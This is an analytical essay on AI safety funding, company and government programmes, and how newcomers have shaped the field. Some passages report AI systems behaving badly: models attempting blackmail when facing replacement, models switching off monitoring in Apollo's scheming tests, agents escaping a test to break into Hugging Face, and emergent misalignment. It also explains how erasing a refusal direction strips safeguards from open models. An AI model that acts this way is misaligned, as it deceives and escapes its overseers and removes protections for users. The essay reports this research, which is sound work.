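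In August 2026, OpenAI made grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and resilience. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the grants as a way for others to test, challenge and build on policy ideas the company had published in April. In October, the chip maker Nvidia promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That sum should not be added to cash grants, because researchers cannot use computing to pay their living expenses.

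### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, could spend far more than any company fellowship. Its shares and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but it gave away about $41 million that year. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion without saying when it would spend the money, and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *New York Times*.

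Much of this money has nothing to do with preventing severe harm from AI. The foundation's first $100 million in life sciences grants supports work on diseases such as Alzheimer's. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces another $50 million for 163 American non-profits, many of which work in local services, the arts or journalism.

The foundation's AI resilience programme, run by the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, covers AI safety. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas for the programme's grants: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the foundation split the $130 million it was finalising in June equally among them, model safety would receive about $33 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025.

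At the start of November, safety researchers could not apply for these grants, and other donors could not easily avoid duplicating them because there was no published list. Donors who fund a project that the foundation was about to support may add nothing, but if they hold back, the project may go unfunded.

The OpenAI Foundation has already hired staff away from other funders. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, joined it in July. Schmidt Sciences, which is funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, had not named a successor by November. Jacob Trefethen, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, left to run the OpenAI Foundation's life sciences work. When experienced grantmakers are scarce, a rich new funder can slow older funders down by hiring their staff.

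The spending may also not last. The OpenAI non-profit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created its for-profit business, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The foundation is much richer now, but nearly all of its wealth depends on the share price of one company.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has at least 100 technical staff, equal to about a sixth of the 600 technical workers McAleese counted worldwide in 2025. The institute's technical staff include former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tells applicants that its staff have "substantial funding and computing resources" but does not say how much.

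The AI Security Institute also pays for research elsewhere. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million for research on making AI systems act as intended. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round supported over 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, which makes the average about £450,000. An earlier programme, described in the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

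The Alignment Project has both public and private backers, including the Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), enough for about 12 grants of average size. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that its money would not influence the choice of projects and would only allow the fund to support more of them. If so, OpenAI's contribution did not displace other funding, unless other backers gave less because it had joined.

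*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology in February 2026, said that a second round of funding would open that summer. The institute later announced that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A laboratory that had planned to hire a researcher with that money would have needed another funder.

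The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI is working with the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation on AI Forge, a programme that funds university research on how to understand, control and test AI systems. Abstracts for the second round were due by 6 November 2026, and each award is worth about $1.5 million over one year. Only American universities can apply. Because a doctorate takes much longer than a year, a professor who wins an award still needs other funding to support a new doctoral student to the end.

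Governments can change these institutes' purposes as well as their budgets. In 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. That is a reason for donors not to leave a subject to the state just because an institute studies it now, though a new name does not prove that the work has changed.

### Who chooses the questions

Fellows at Anthropic work on what the company considers its most important safety questions. Its researchers propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. For example, one fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The method can block whole classes of attacks based on only a handful of examples, and it became a key part of the safeguards Anthropic used when it released more capable models. Anthropic needed something like this for its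 own products, so a donor who paid for the same work would probably have replaced money the company would have spent anyway.

Company-funded research can still produce unwelcome results. In another project, Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models from various developers in simulated workplaces. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between their goals and their simulated employer's, some models from several developers behaved harmfully, including by attempting blackmail. Anthropic published these results even though they were unlikely to help it sell AI agents to businesses. But a company can more easily publish research on a problem the whole industry shares than pay someone to argue against releasing its next model.

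Donors do pay for that kind of opposition. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to support efforts to restrict AI through speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The Global Technology Risk Foundation in Berlin has funded The AI Whistleblower Initiative as well as Apollo Research. Companies have little reason to train people for this work because its success could cost them money or delay their products.

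Some donors also take steps to stay independent of the companies. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to give about $100 million in 2026, accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees or governments. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it normally directs the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it does not profit from policies it helps bring about.

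Paying for outside scrutiny is not enough if an AI company refuses access. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Donors had paid to build an organisation that could investigate, but only OpenAI could give it access.

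OpenAI extended such access to Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, their staff can examine source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No donor could buy these materials. METR can also decide what to look for in one of its two assessments. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to outside scrutiny.

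Critics thought the access was far narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered outsiders in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

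Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish its own conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to hide information merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI approves the employees Apollo speaks to and can limit the evidence Apollo publishes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Outsiders may therefore have to trust a conclusion they cannot check. An assessor that also relied on OpenAI for income would be harder to trust, so donors have good reason to keep funding such organisations even when companies would gladly pay instead.

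Donors are not fully independent of AI companies either. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares. If donors come to depend on this wealth, a fall in the companies' value would cut donations just as the companies were looking for savings in their own safety programmes, leaving donors less able to replace the lost company money. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune reduces this risk but does not remove it.

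### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who in 2026 launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that advises donors on grants, thinks that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier AI companies. He believes the companies' incentives therefore largely determine how hard the field thinks AI alignment is and how close it thinks anyone is to building superintelligent systems safely, and this worries him. A company that plans to release a more powerful model next year has a reason to prefer optimistic views on both questions.

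If Habryka is right, field-building could strengthen the companies' influence by sending them more people who share one outlook. He suggests that the world might be better off if existing academic fields thought about AI in their own ways. Those fields would probably reason less well about AI, but a few companies would find it harder to sway them all. He also wonders whether the AI safety field could protect itself with something like journals, formal membership or courts. One reader complained that this was too vague for anyone who wanted to help.

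Habryka's claim that companies employ over half of the field's talent is his own judgement. By McAleese's headcounts for 2022 and 2023, the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic made up at most slightly more than a quarter of technical safety workers. Those teams have probably grown since, but the claim may still hold only if a typical company researcher counts for more than one elsewhere.

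It is also unclear whether joining a company makes people more optimistic or whether optimists are more willing to join. If the jobs change people's views, a donor who pays ten researchers to stay outside the companies preserves ten independent opinions. If company staff are more optimistic only because optimists choose those jobs, the ten would probably have kept their opinions wherever they worked.

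The best reply to Habryka is that some safety research requires resources that only companies have. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it argued that frontier developers are uniquely able to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. Donors can pay for some computing, but they cannot supply a model that a company has not released, and few could match company salaries for long. A researcher who joins a company may also be able to change how it trains its next model, while an outsider might fail to do so even if better informed.

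OpenAI also accepted part of the case for independence, saying that outside teams can explore ideas that do not fit any one organisation's plans. Mia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents of research, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that independent teams were needed to test "different assumptions and approaches". Neither statement commits OpenAI to funding people who think it should slow down.

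### What still depends on donors

Companies have taken over much of the cost of employing researchers who study current models, and they now pay for some of their training as well. Their share of training is still small. Anthropic has had 200 fellows in nearly two years, while Kairos and Constellation expect research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. A donor is most likely to replace company spending when paying to train a strong programmer whom a company would have trained in the same subject, and much less likely to when paying to train someone the company would have rejected.

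Donors still pay for most of the steps before a company would consider hiring someone. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year, averaging about $7,200. It decides on small grants in about five days and offers up to $200,000 to people who want to leave another career to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. A company has little reason to fund a career change if the person will probably end up working somewhere else. Coefficient Giving has handed its own programme for career changers to BlueDot, but donors still fund it.

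Donors can also fund people whom companies and governments exclude. AI Forge is open only to American universities, and Mercor, a company that supplies human experts through its platform, limits its $5 million safety fund to applicants from the United States and Britain. Among donors, the Global Technology Risk Foundation has €50 million to spend over three to seven years on people anywhere in the world, at any career stage. Astralis funds safety work and international cooperation in Asia, including China, where American companies or the American government would find it hard to build the same trust.

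Donors are not always more dependable than governments. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, although the Transformative AI Fund replaced it, and the Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the programme. A student who needs four or five years of support could therefore lose a place on that fellowship while AI Forge offers one-year awards and the Alignment Project has no second round. A donor willing to commit to funding a whole doctorate may still determine whether such a student can complete one.

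## Whether later entrants still set the field's direction

Anthropic's fellows mostly choose among questions that the company's researchers propose. If newcomers everywhere do the same, a recruit in 2026 only adds labour to directions others chose, and the special value Ord saw in setting the field's course early is gone. This matters for field-building because someone who opens up a neglected topic can be worth many times as much as someone who joins a popular one. The best evidence that newcomers can still open up neglected topics is work by people who joined after 2020 and changed what others in the field study.

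### New work since 2020

Marius Hobbhahn learned about AI risk in his first week at university in 2015, when someone gave him Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He began safety research in 2022, alongside a doctorate in machine learning, and paused the doctorate to join MATS in early 2023. There he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model with the wrong goals behaves well in training because its developers would otherwise change it. As far as he could tell, nobody was testing models for this, so he founded Apollo Research to do it.

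In December 2024 Apollo published tests of six leading models. It gave each model a goal, then planted information showing that the developers wanted something else or planned to replace the model. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by switching off a monitoring system. The scenarios were artificial, so the results show that the models could scheme but not how often they do so in ordinary use. OpenAI still took the problem seriously enough to work on it with Apollo, and in September 2025 they reported a training method that reduced hidden misbehaviour about thirtyfold without eliminating it.

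Newcomers also helped start the use of sparse autoencoders to interpret language models, which became one of the most popular lines of interpretability research. A single unit inside a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to tell what the model is representing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the model's activity into a few features from a very large set, so that each feature is more likely to have one meaning. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and four colleagues, who included MATS participants, showed that features found this way in small language models were easier to interpret than those found by other methods.

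In 2024, Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on one of its commercial models, and Google DeepMind released a large open set of them for other researchers. In March 2025, a DeepMind team cut back its work on the method, partly because a simpler technique was better at detecting harmful requests. Many researchers had changed direction because of sparse autoencoders, but it is still unclear how much this has improved safety.

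In a project that began at MATS in the winter of 2023–24, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chatbots refuse harmful requests. For each of 13 open models, they averaged the internal activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and the difference between the two averages gave them a single direction in the model's activity. Erasing this direction made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Anyone with a copy of an open model could therefore disable its refusals cheaply, and people soon used the technique to make uncensored versions.

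Their supervisor, Neel Nanda, was a later entrant too. He nearly took a job in finance in 2020, but instead spent a year on three AI safety internships, then learned interpretability from Chris Olah at Anthropic. Within about four years of those internships, he was helping newer people choose and carry out their own projects.

Jesse Hoogland, another MATS participant, drew on singular learning theory, which came from outside AI safety. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, which uses geometry to explain which solutions a learning system settles on. In 2023 Hoogland and others, including the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet, founded Timaeus to use the theory to study how abilities form during training. In early experiments they found that a small language model learned in stages, starting with common word pairs and ending with the ability to continue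 patterns from earlier in a text. A quantity from the theory helped them locate the boundaries between stages. If this works on large models, developers might notice a dangerous change before training ends. The approach has a much smaller following than sparse autoencoders.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising result in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, so flawed code alone did not cause it.

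Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, they asked other researchers to predict the results, and most did not expect what happened. OpenAI then ran its own study, using sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the bad behaviour. It was therefore working on a question that newcomers had raised, with a tool that other newcomers had helped develop.

### How much of it was new

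Most of this work built on older ideas. Hobbhahn's mentor at MATS, Evan Hubinger, had helped write the 2019 paper that introduced deceptive alignment. Lee Sharkey, the senior author of the sparse autoencoder paper, had published early results on the method with colleagues in 2022. Owain Evans, who led the research group behind emergent misalignment, had worked at FHI in the 2010s.

Someone else would also have done some of this work soon afterwards. Anthropic published its own study of sparse autoencoders within a month of Cunningham's, so without the newcomers the field would probably have reached the same results only slightly later. It is less clear that someone else would soon have discovered emergent misalignment, because specialists did not expect it. But many people were training models on narrow tasks, and one of them might have noticed it within a year or two.

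Timaeus is the clearest case of a newcomer bringing in an idea from elsewhere, and it has probably changed other people's work the least. This may be because researchers take up a result more quickly when they already have the tools and vocabulary for it. A list of widely adopted work will therefore mostly contain extensions of existing agendas, and it may take many more years to judge the influence of people who bring unfamiliar ideas.

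A mentor's role also affects how much credit a newcomer should get for a change of direction. If a mentor would have given a promising question to any of five capable fellows, the one who gets it may do excellent research, but the mentor chose the direction. Hobbhahn's case is different because he chose the problem himself and then built an organisation around it.

These examples also don't show how often newcomers succeed. At least four of the five cases above involved MATS participants, or about one success per 160 of the program's roughly 630 alumni. At summer 2026 rates, stipends and computing for 160 fellows would cost about $4.3 million. If only one in four of these successes gave the field a direction it would not otherwise have found, each such direction would cost about $17 million, before mentors' time and other expenses. A fuller list of successes would lower that figure. A funder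 could reasonably pay that much for a direction that later occupies hundreds of people, but not for one that the field would have found a month later anyway.

Survivorship bias also affects memories of the founders, because people remember the early researchers whose ideas lasted and forget those whose work in 2015 led nowhere. The founders had few competitors, so they needed less originality to be the first to work on a topic. Nobody has compared founders with later entrants by following everyone who entered the field.

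### Counting events since 2005

A genealogy of AI safety published in 2026 lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, so it does not rely on a few successes. The events involve 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions, and include the founding of organisations, publications, grants and public statements. Each entry gives the year, the direction, a source and a level of confidence. To see how attention had changed, the compiler also searched a large collection of research papers for phrases associated with 23 directions.

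Foundations and strategy, the work most closely associated with the founders, fell from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60 per cent. Foundations and strategy includes broad reasoning about threats to humanity's future, MIRI's mathematical study of idealised agents, research on how machines could learn human values, and forecasting.

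However, the compiler found only nine events for 2005–2013, so 67 per cent is six events, or less than one a year. For 2024 to mid-2026 there are 82 events other than grants, so 6 per cent is about five, or roughly two a year. The share fell because people did far more of everything else. The compiler also searched recent years much more thoroughly, so the counts do not show whether foundational work grew or shrank. Its old institutions do seem to have declined, since FHI closed in April 2024 and MIRI turned from research to communications and policy the same year.

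The genealogy does not record when each person joined the field, so a change in research topics does not show that newcomers caused it. People who were in the field before 2020 started much of the newer work. Olah's series of articles on the internal circuits of neural networks began in March 2020, after he had spent years on the subject. Beth Barnes had worked at OpenAI before she set up the group that became METR, which helped establish tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI before Redwood developed AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

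The counts can also understate the founders' influence. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published an influential paper on training AI systems with human judgements about which behaviour is better. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots. The genealogy lists no events after 2017 for this direction, then called reward modelling, yet papers on it and related methods have multiplied.

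| Subject of papers | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and related training methods | 25 | 1,777 | 71-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 69 | 657 | 10-fold |
| AI safety in general, with each paper counted once | 351 | 3,813 | 11-fold |

Most researchers who use human feedback now do so to make better products, so they no longer count as working on safety, but they are still following a course that a few early researchers set. The evidence from interpretability points the other way. Papers on it increased tenfold, but safety papers overall increased slightly faster. These are counts of phrases, and a new phrase can catch on years after the work it describes begins, so the exact figures matter less than the large differences.

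The genealogy also lists 24 new organisations in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many have only one to five staff and specialise in interpretability, security or a particular kind of evaluation. People could evidently still start organisations. But six new companies that study the inside of language models are pursuing much the same direction, and the data give the founding of a two-person start-up the same weight as the founding of FHI.

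### What the main funder will support

In 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote that he could not think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping AI safety who could still get money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He named more than a dozen people, including Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He later clarified that he meant money for the work those people considered most important, and said that Christiano and Carl Shulman were probably exceptions. One reader objected that many early researchers did not need grants because they now worked for companies or governments. This did not reassure Habryka much, because he thinks company researchers face worse incentives.

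Habryka explained this in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode from April 2025. He believed that Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Good Ventures with Cari Tuna, became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. In his view, a project therefore had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, which is hard for anything unusual. Habryka has a stake in the dispute because his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, was among those he said could no longer get the money.

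Part of his account is on the public record. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave some areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones in the near future. It also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. A funder can exclude many new ideas with little change to its total spending, because new directions need little money at first. Timaeus began with about $140,000, or 0.04 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025.

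Moskovitz accepted that reputation mattered but thought Habryka's explanation was too narrow. According to comments quoted alongside the episode, he also considered his energy, attention and political influence "more finite than capital". He felt responsible for what he funded and wanted other donors to share the work of choosing and defending it. These reasons help explain his decisions, but they do not help a researcher whose idea has no other likely funder.

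Luke Muehlhauser gave Open Philanthropy's most detailed public answer. Much of the argument was about work with American conservatives, which Habryka thought the funder would hardly support. Muehlhauser replied that Good Ventures had ruled out only some conservative policy advocacy, and that his team regularly recommended such projects to other donors. He said millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching the team had found few projects that met its standard. He also said that Open Philanthropy would consider another grant to ARC, a research group that Christiano founded.

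Muehlhauser added that outsiders usually guess wrongly about why a proposal failed, and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major points. This did not satisfy Habryka, who thought that other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations and that Good Ventures still provided about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser rejected this figure, particularly for his own team. The two were also talking about different things, since a funder can support many people who disagree with it while still avoiding subjects that would take up too much of its donor's attention.

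Later events give each of them some support. Habryka had guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood could not get a grant if it applied in 2024, but Coefficient Giving has since given it large grants. Good Ventures' restrictions had been real, but a change of mind by the couple behind it was enough to loosen them. By October 2025 it was willing to consider research on the moral status of AI, more kinds of conservative policy work and some of the broad strategic research that FHI used to do.

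Funders also influence the field's direction through the work they encourage. Another critic argued that Open Philanthropy's leaders trusted AI companies too much, and so had steered many people towards testing models and drafting safety policies for the companies to adopt voluntarily. Muehlhauser's staff outline the organisation they want before they recruit a founder, so they have already decided much of its direction, even if the founder is excellent.

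Later entrants can also influence the field's direction. The students and recent graduates Muehlhauser hired helped set his team's strategy as well as make grants. A young grantmaker may therefore influence the field's direction more than a researcher with ten years' experience. However, fewer people work in grantmaking than in research, and grantmakers depend on the donor's continued trust.

The genealogy's figures, in which governments appear to begin overtaking philanthropists as funders around 2023, make this dependence look smaller than it is. They count government budgets that officials had announced but not necessarily spent, and include only $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy over the whole period. Coefficient Giving says it committed twice that amount in 2025 alone. Government money also supports some newer subjects, especially model testing, but it is less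 likely to help someone whose idea does not yet have a name.

### The case for more founders

In 2023, shortly after starting Apollo, Hobbhahn argued more broadly for new organisations, because existing ones were growing too slowly to hire the people who could contribute. He was turning away applicants who could have done useful work, and he saw other organisations do the same. He roughly guessed that the field had twice as many people as jobs if he counted only those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many if he included those who would need up to six months and a good mentor.

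Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 per person for a year. More than half might fail, but he thought little would be lost, because many of the staff would otherwise have been unable to work on safety. He would have given at least $500,000 to develop Hoogland's work on singular learning theory. He admitted that he was biased and had no solid method for estimating how many people's skills were going unused. At about that time, an Open Philanthropy programme officer said the funder was keen to support new organisations but warned founders not to expect to raise money from it easily.

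Some people objected that the field lacked good research agendas rather than organisations. Hobbhahn replied that a new group could spend a year repeating or extending other people's work and develop its own ideas as it learned. This is a sensible way to train research leaders, but it means that many new organisations would add nothing new to the field's direction at first, and some never would. Their value in those years would come from employing people whom others could not hire.

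Ryan Kidd of MATS argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that potential founders choose other work or leave partly because the field admires researchers and prolific writers more than people who build organisations. He wants the field to give founders more recognition and make it easier to start and expand organisations. Kidd says that his claims have less support than he would like, and that he has an obvious conflict of interest as a founder himself.

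One objection is that great founders succeed without help. Kidd grants that many do, but points to the successful companies that came through Y Combinator, an American programme that gives start-ups money and advice. Y Combinator chooses promising founders, just as a selective fellowship chooses promising researchers, so these companies might have succeeded anyway. The example shows that founders who get help can succeed, but not how many founders need it.

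Another reader suggested that the field's leading examples of founders might be the people behind OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, companies whose effect on safety is bitterly disputed. The reader agreed that many more people should start organisations, but thought the best safety organisations came from people who had also written a lot and understood the problem well. If so, writers and founders shouldn't be treated as separate groups. Hobbhahn, for example, had a research background and a problem in mind when he started Apollo.

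A third reader thought the main reason to found an organisation was to do work that everyone else was neglecting. Goodfire already does conventional interpretability research and METR already tests models, so people who want to do either can join them. A new kind of test may need a new organisation. Andon Labs, for example, has models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period, which can reveal failures that short tests miss.

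Twenty groups of five would cost $10 million to $30 million a year at the rates Hobbhahn proposed, or at most 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. The money is now easier to find than it was in 2023. A funder would still need people who can recognise promising ideas before they have produced results and are willing to back some that their colleagues consider strange.

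## Whether growth lowered research quality and weakened founding norms

Funders can more easily judge projects that produce results within months. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that this has drawn most of the field towards easy problems rather than important ones. Other critics say that much safety research only measures progress that would have happened anyway as models improved, or that people became less candid and less cautious once the field could offer careers. If any of these critics is right, the field's headcount overstates how much useful work it does and how much a typical recruit adds. A recruit who avoids these faults would add more than the headcount suggests, because few others are doing the same work.

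### Easy problems

Wentworth compares safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant or a fellowship. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. The field therefore keeps Bob rather than Alice, whether or not his topic matters.

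Wentworth thinks many newcomers also avoid hard problems. When they can't see how to begin, they switch to an easier version and justify it afterwards, for example by saying it will help with the next generation of AI systems, which can then solve the rest. He mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, which brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks the central problems require roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He would recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing field.

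In his essay, he assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. One later reviewer wrote that he was wrong about easily checked facts, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can make progress on. Another reviewer found his account of flinching insightful, but thought people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

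Alice and Bob could have made the same choices in a field of 50 people. Growth may make the pattern worse, because funders who know fewer applicants personally have to rely more on visible results. But the number of people working on hard problems can hold steady even as their share falls. In the genealogy of the field, for example, the share of foundational work fell steeply, but the number of foundational events recorded per year did not. Growth does damage here only if it draws people like Alice away from hard problems they would otherwise have kept working on, and nobody seems to have counted such people.

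### Safety tests that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measure safety or just how capable a model is. If they measure capability, a company can train a larger model and present its better score as progress on safety.

To get a single measure of capability, the researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score.

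Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the more capable model always does worse on safety. They counted anything below 0.4 as low. By comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

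| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA, used in research on overseeing AI | It answers graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
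| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability, and small differences in a test's design could decide whether it did. For example, two common measures of calibration both assess whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One also rewards the model for being right, so its correlation with accuracy across language models was about 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for the other.

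If bigger models avoid misconceptions anyway, a recruit who spends years on that problem mostly does what AI companies would have done without them. Bigger models flatter their users more, so a researcher who works on flattery is less likely to duplicate the companies' progress. A test's correlation with general capability is only a rough guide. A low correlation does not make a test good, and a researcher can still learn from a test with a high correlation by comparing two methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that people tend to abandon such precautions once a test becomes popular.

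The study suggests three reasons why capability work passes for safety work. People assume that whatever a safety team or a famous safety researcher produces must be about safety, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary projects as safety to win grants. The last practice should become more common as grants increase. But the study covers only models available in 2024, so it cannot show whether the problem has grown. It also leaves out subjects that had no well-established tests, including interpretability. Repeating the analysis on each year's new tests would reveal any trend, but nobody seems to have done so.

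Wentworth and Ren's team would also disagree about how to improve the research. Wentworth wants more people to confront the problem in its most abstract form. Ren and colleagues call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research, because intuitive arguments were poor at predicting which tests would track capability. If a theorist switched to measuring how models behave, Ren's team might consider it an improvement, while Wentworth might see another person choosing easier work over the hard problem. Their shared dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence that quality has fallen by any one standard.

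### Candour and caution

In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Oliver Habryka (2023) explained why a shared workspace for the field might do harm. He gave the fraud at FTX as the obvious example of how community-building can go wrong. He thought FTX was unusual in scale, but that its attitudes to honesty and to justifying plans by their expected results were not very far from the community's normal ones. He stressed that he was unsure of the details.

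Habryka has since described how money can have this effect without anyone setting out to lie. A funder sets a standard in good faith, applicants try to meet the standard rather than serve its purpose, and everyone ends up misled. He says people started projects on dubious grounds to appeal to FTX while it was giving money away, and he thinks the same happens around Coefficient Giving. Someone who had spent ten years in the community replied that they had never seen people routinely plan to mislead others, and that FTX was an extreme case. Habryka agreed that he had not shown his examples were typical.

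Withholding criticism can also mislead people. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* reports that some effective altruists do this because they fear annoying an important funder. Its only evidence is what people told its author, but the fear is understandable in a field that gets most of its money from one source.

Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI, argues in a detailed history, *What just happened?* (2026), that researchers went to AI companies intending to advance safety faster than capabilities, and then accepted convenient arguments for making models more powerful. One argument was that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a dangerous jump later. Ngo says people applied it in turn to better algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace.

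Ngo says colleagues seldom objected because they were afraid to criticise powerful people and believed in assuming good faith. He includes himself in this criticism, saying that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI and that he once downvoted a post about the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies because he worried about alienating OpenAI.

Most of the people Ngo discusses joined the field early. Paul Christiano was doing significant safety research by 2013, and Shane Legg gave talks about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind. If Ngo is right, the founding norms weakened among early members once companies could offer them money, status and influence, and the same might have happened if the field had stayed small. Growth could still make candour harder by making more people's jobs depend on the companies and a few donors. Ngo himself thinks alignment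 researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of similar size.

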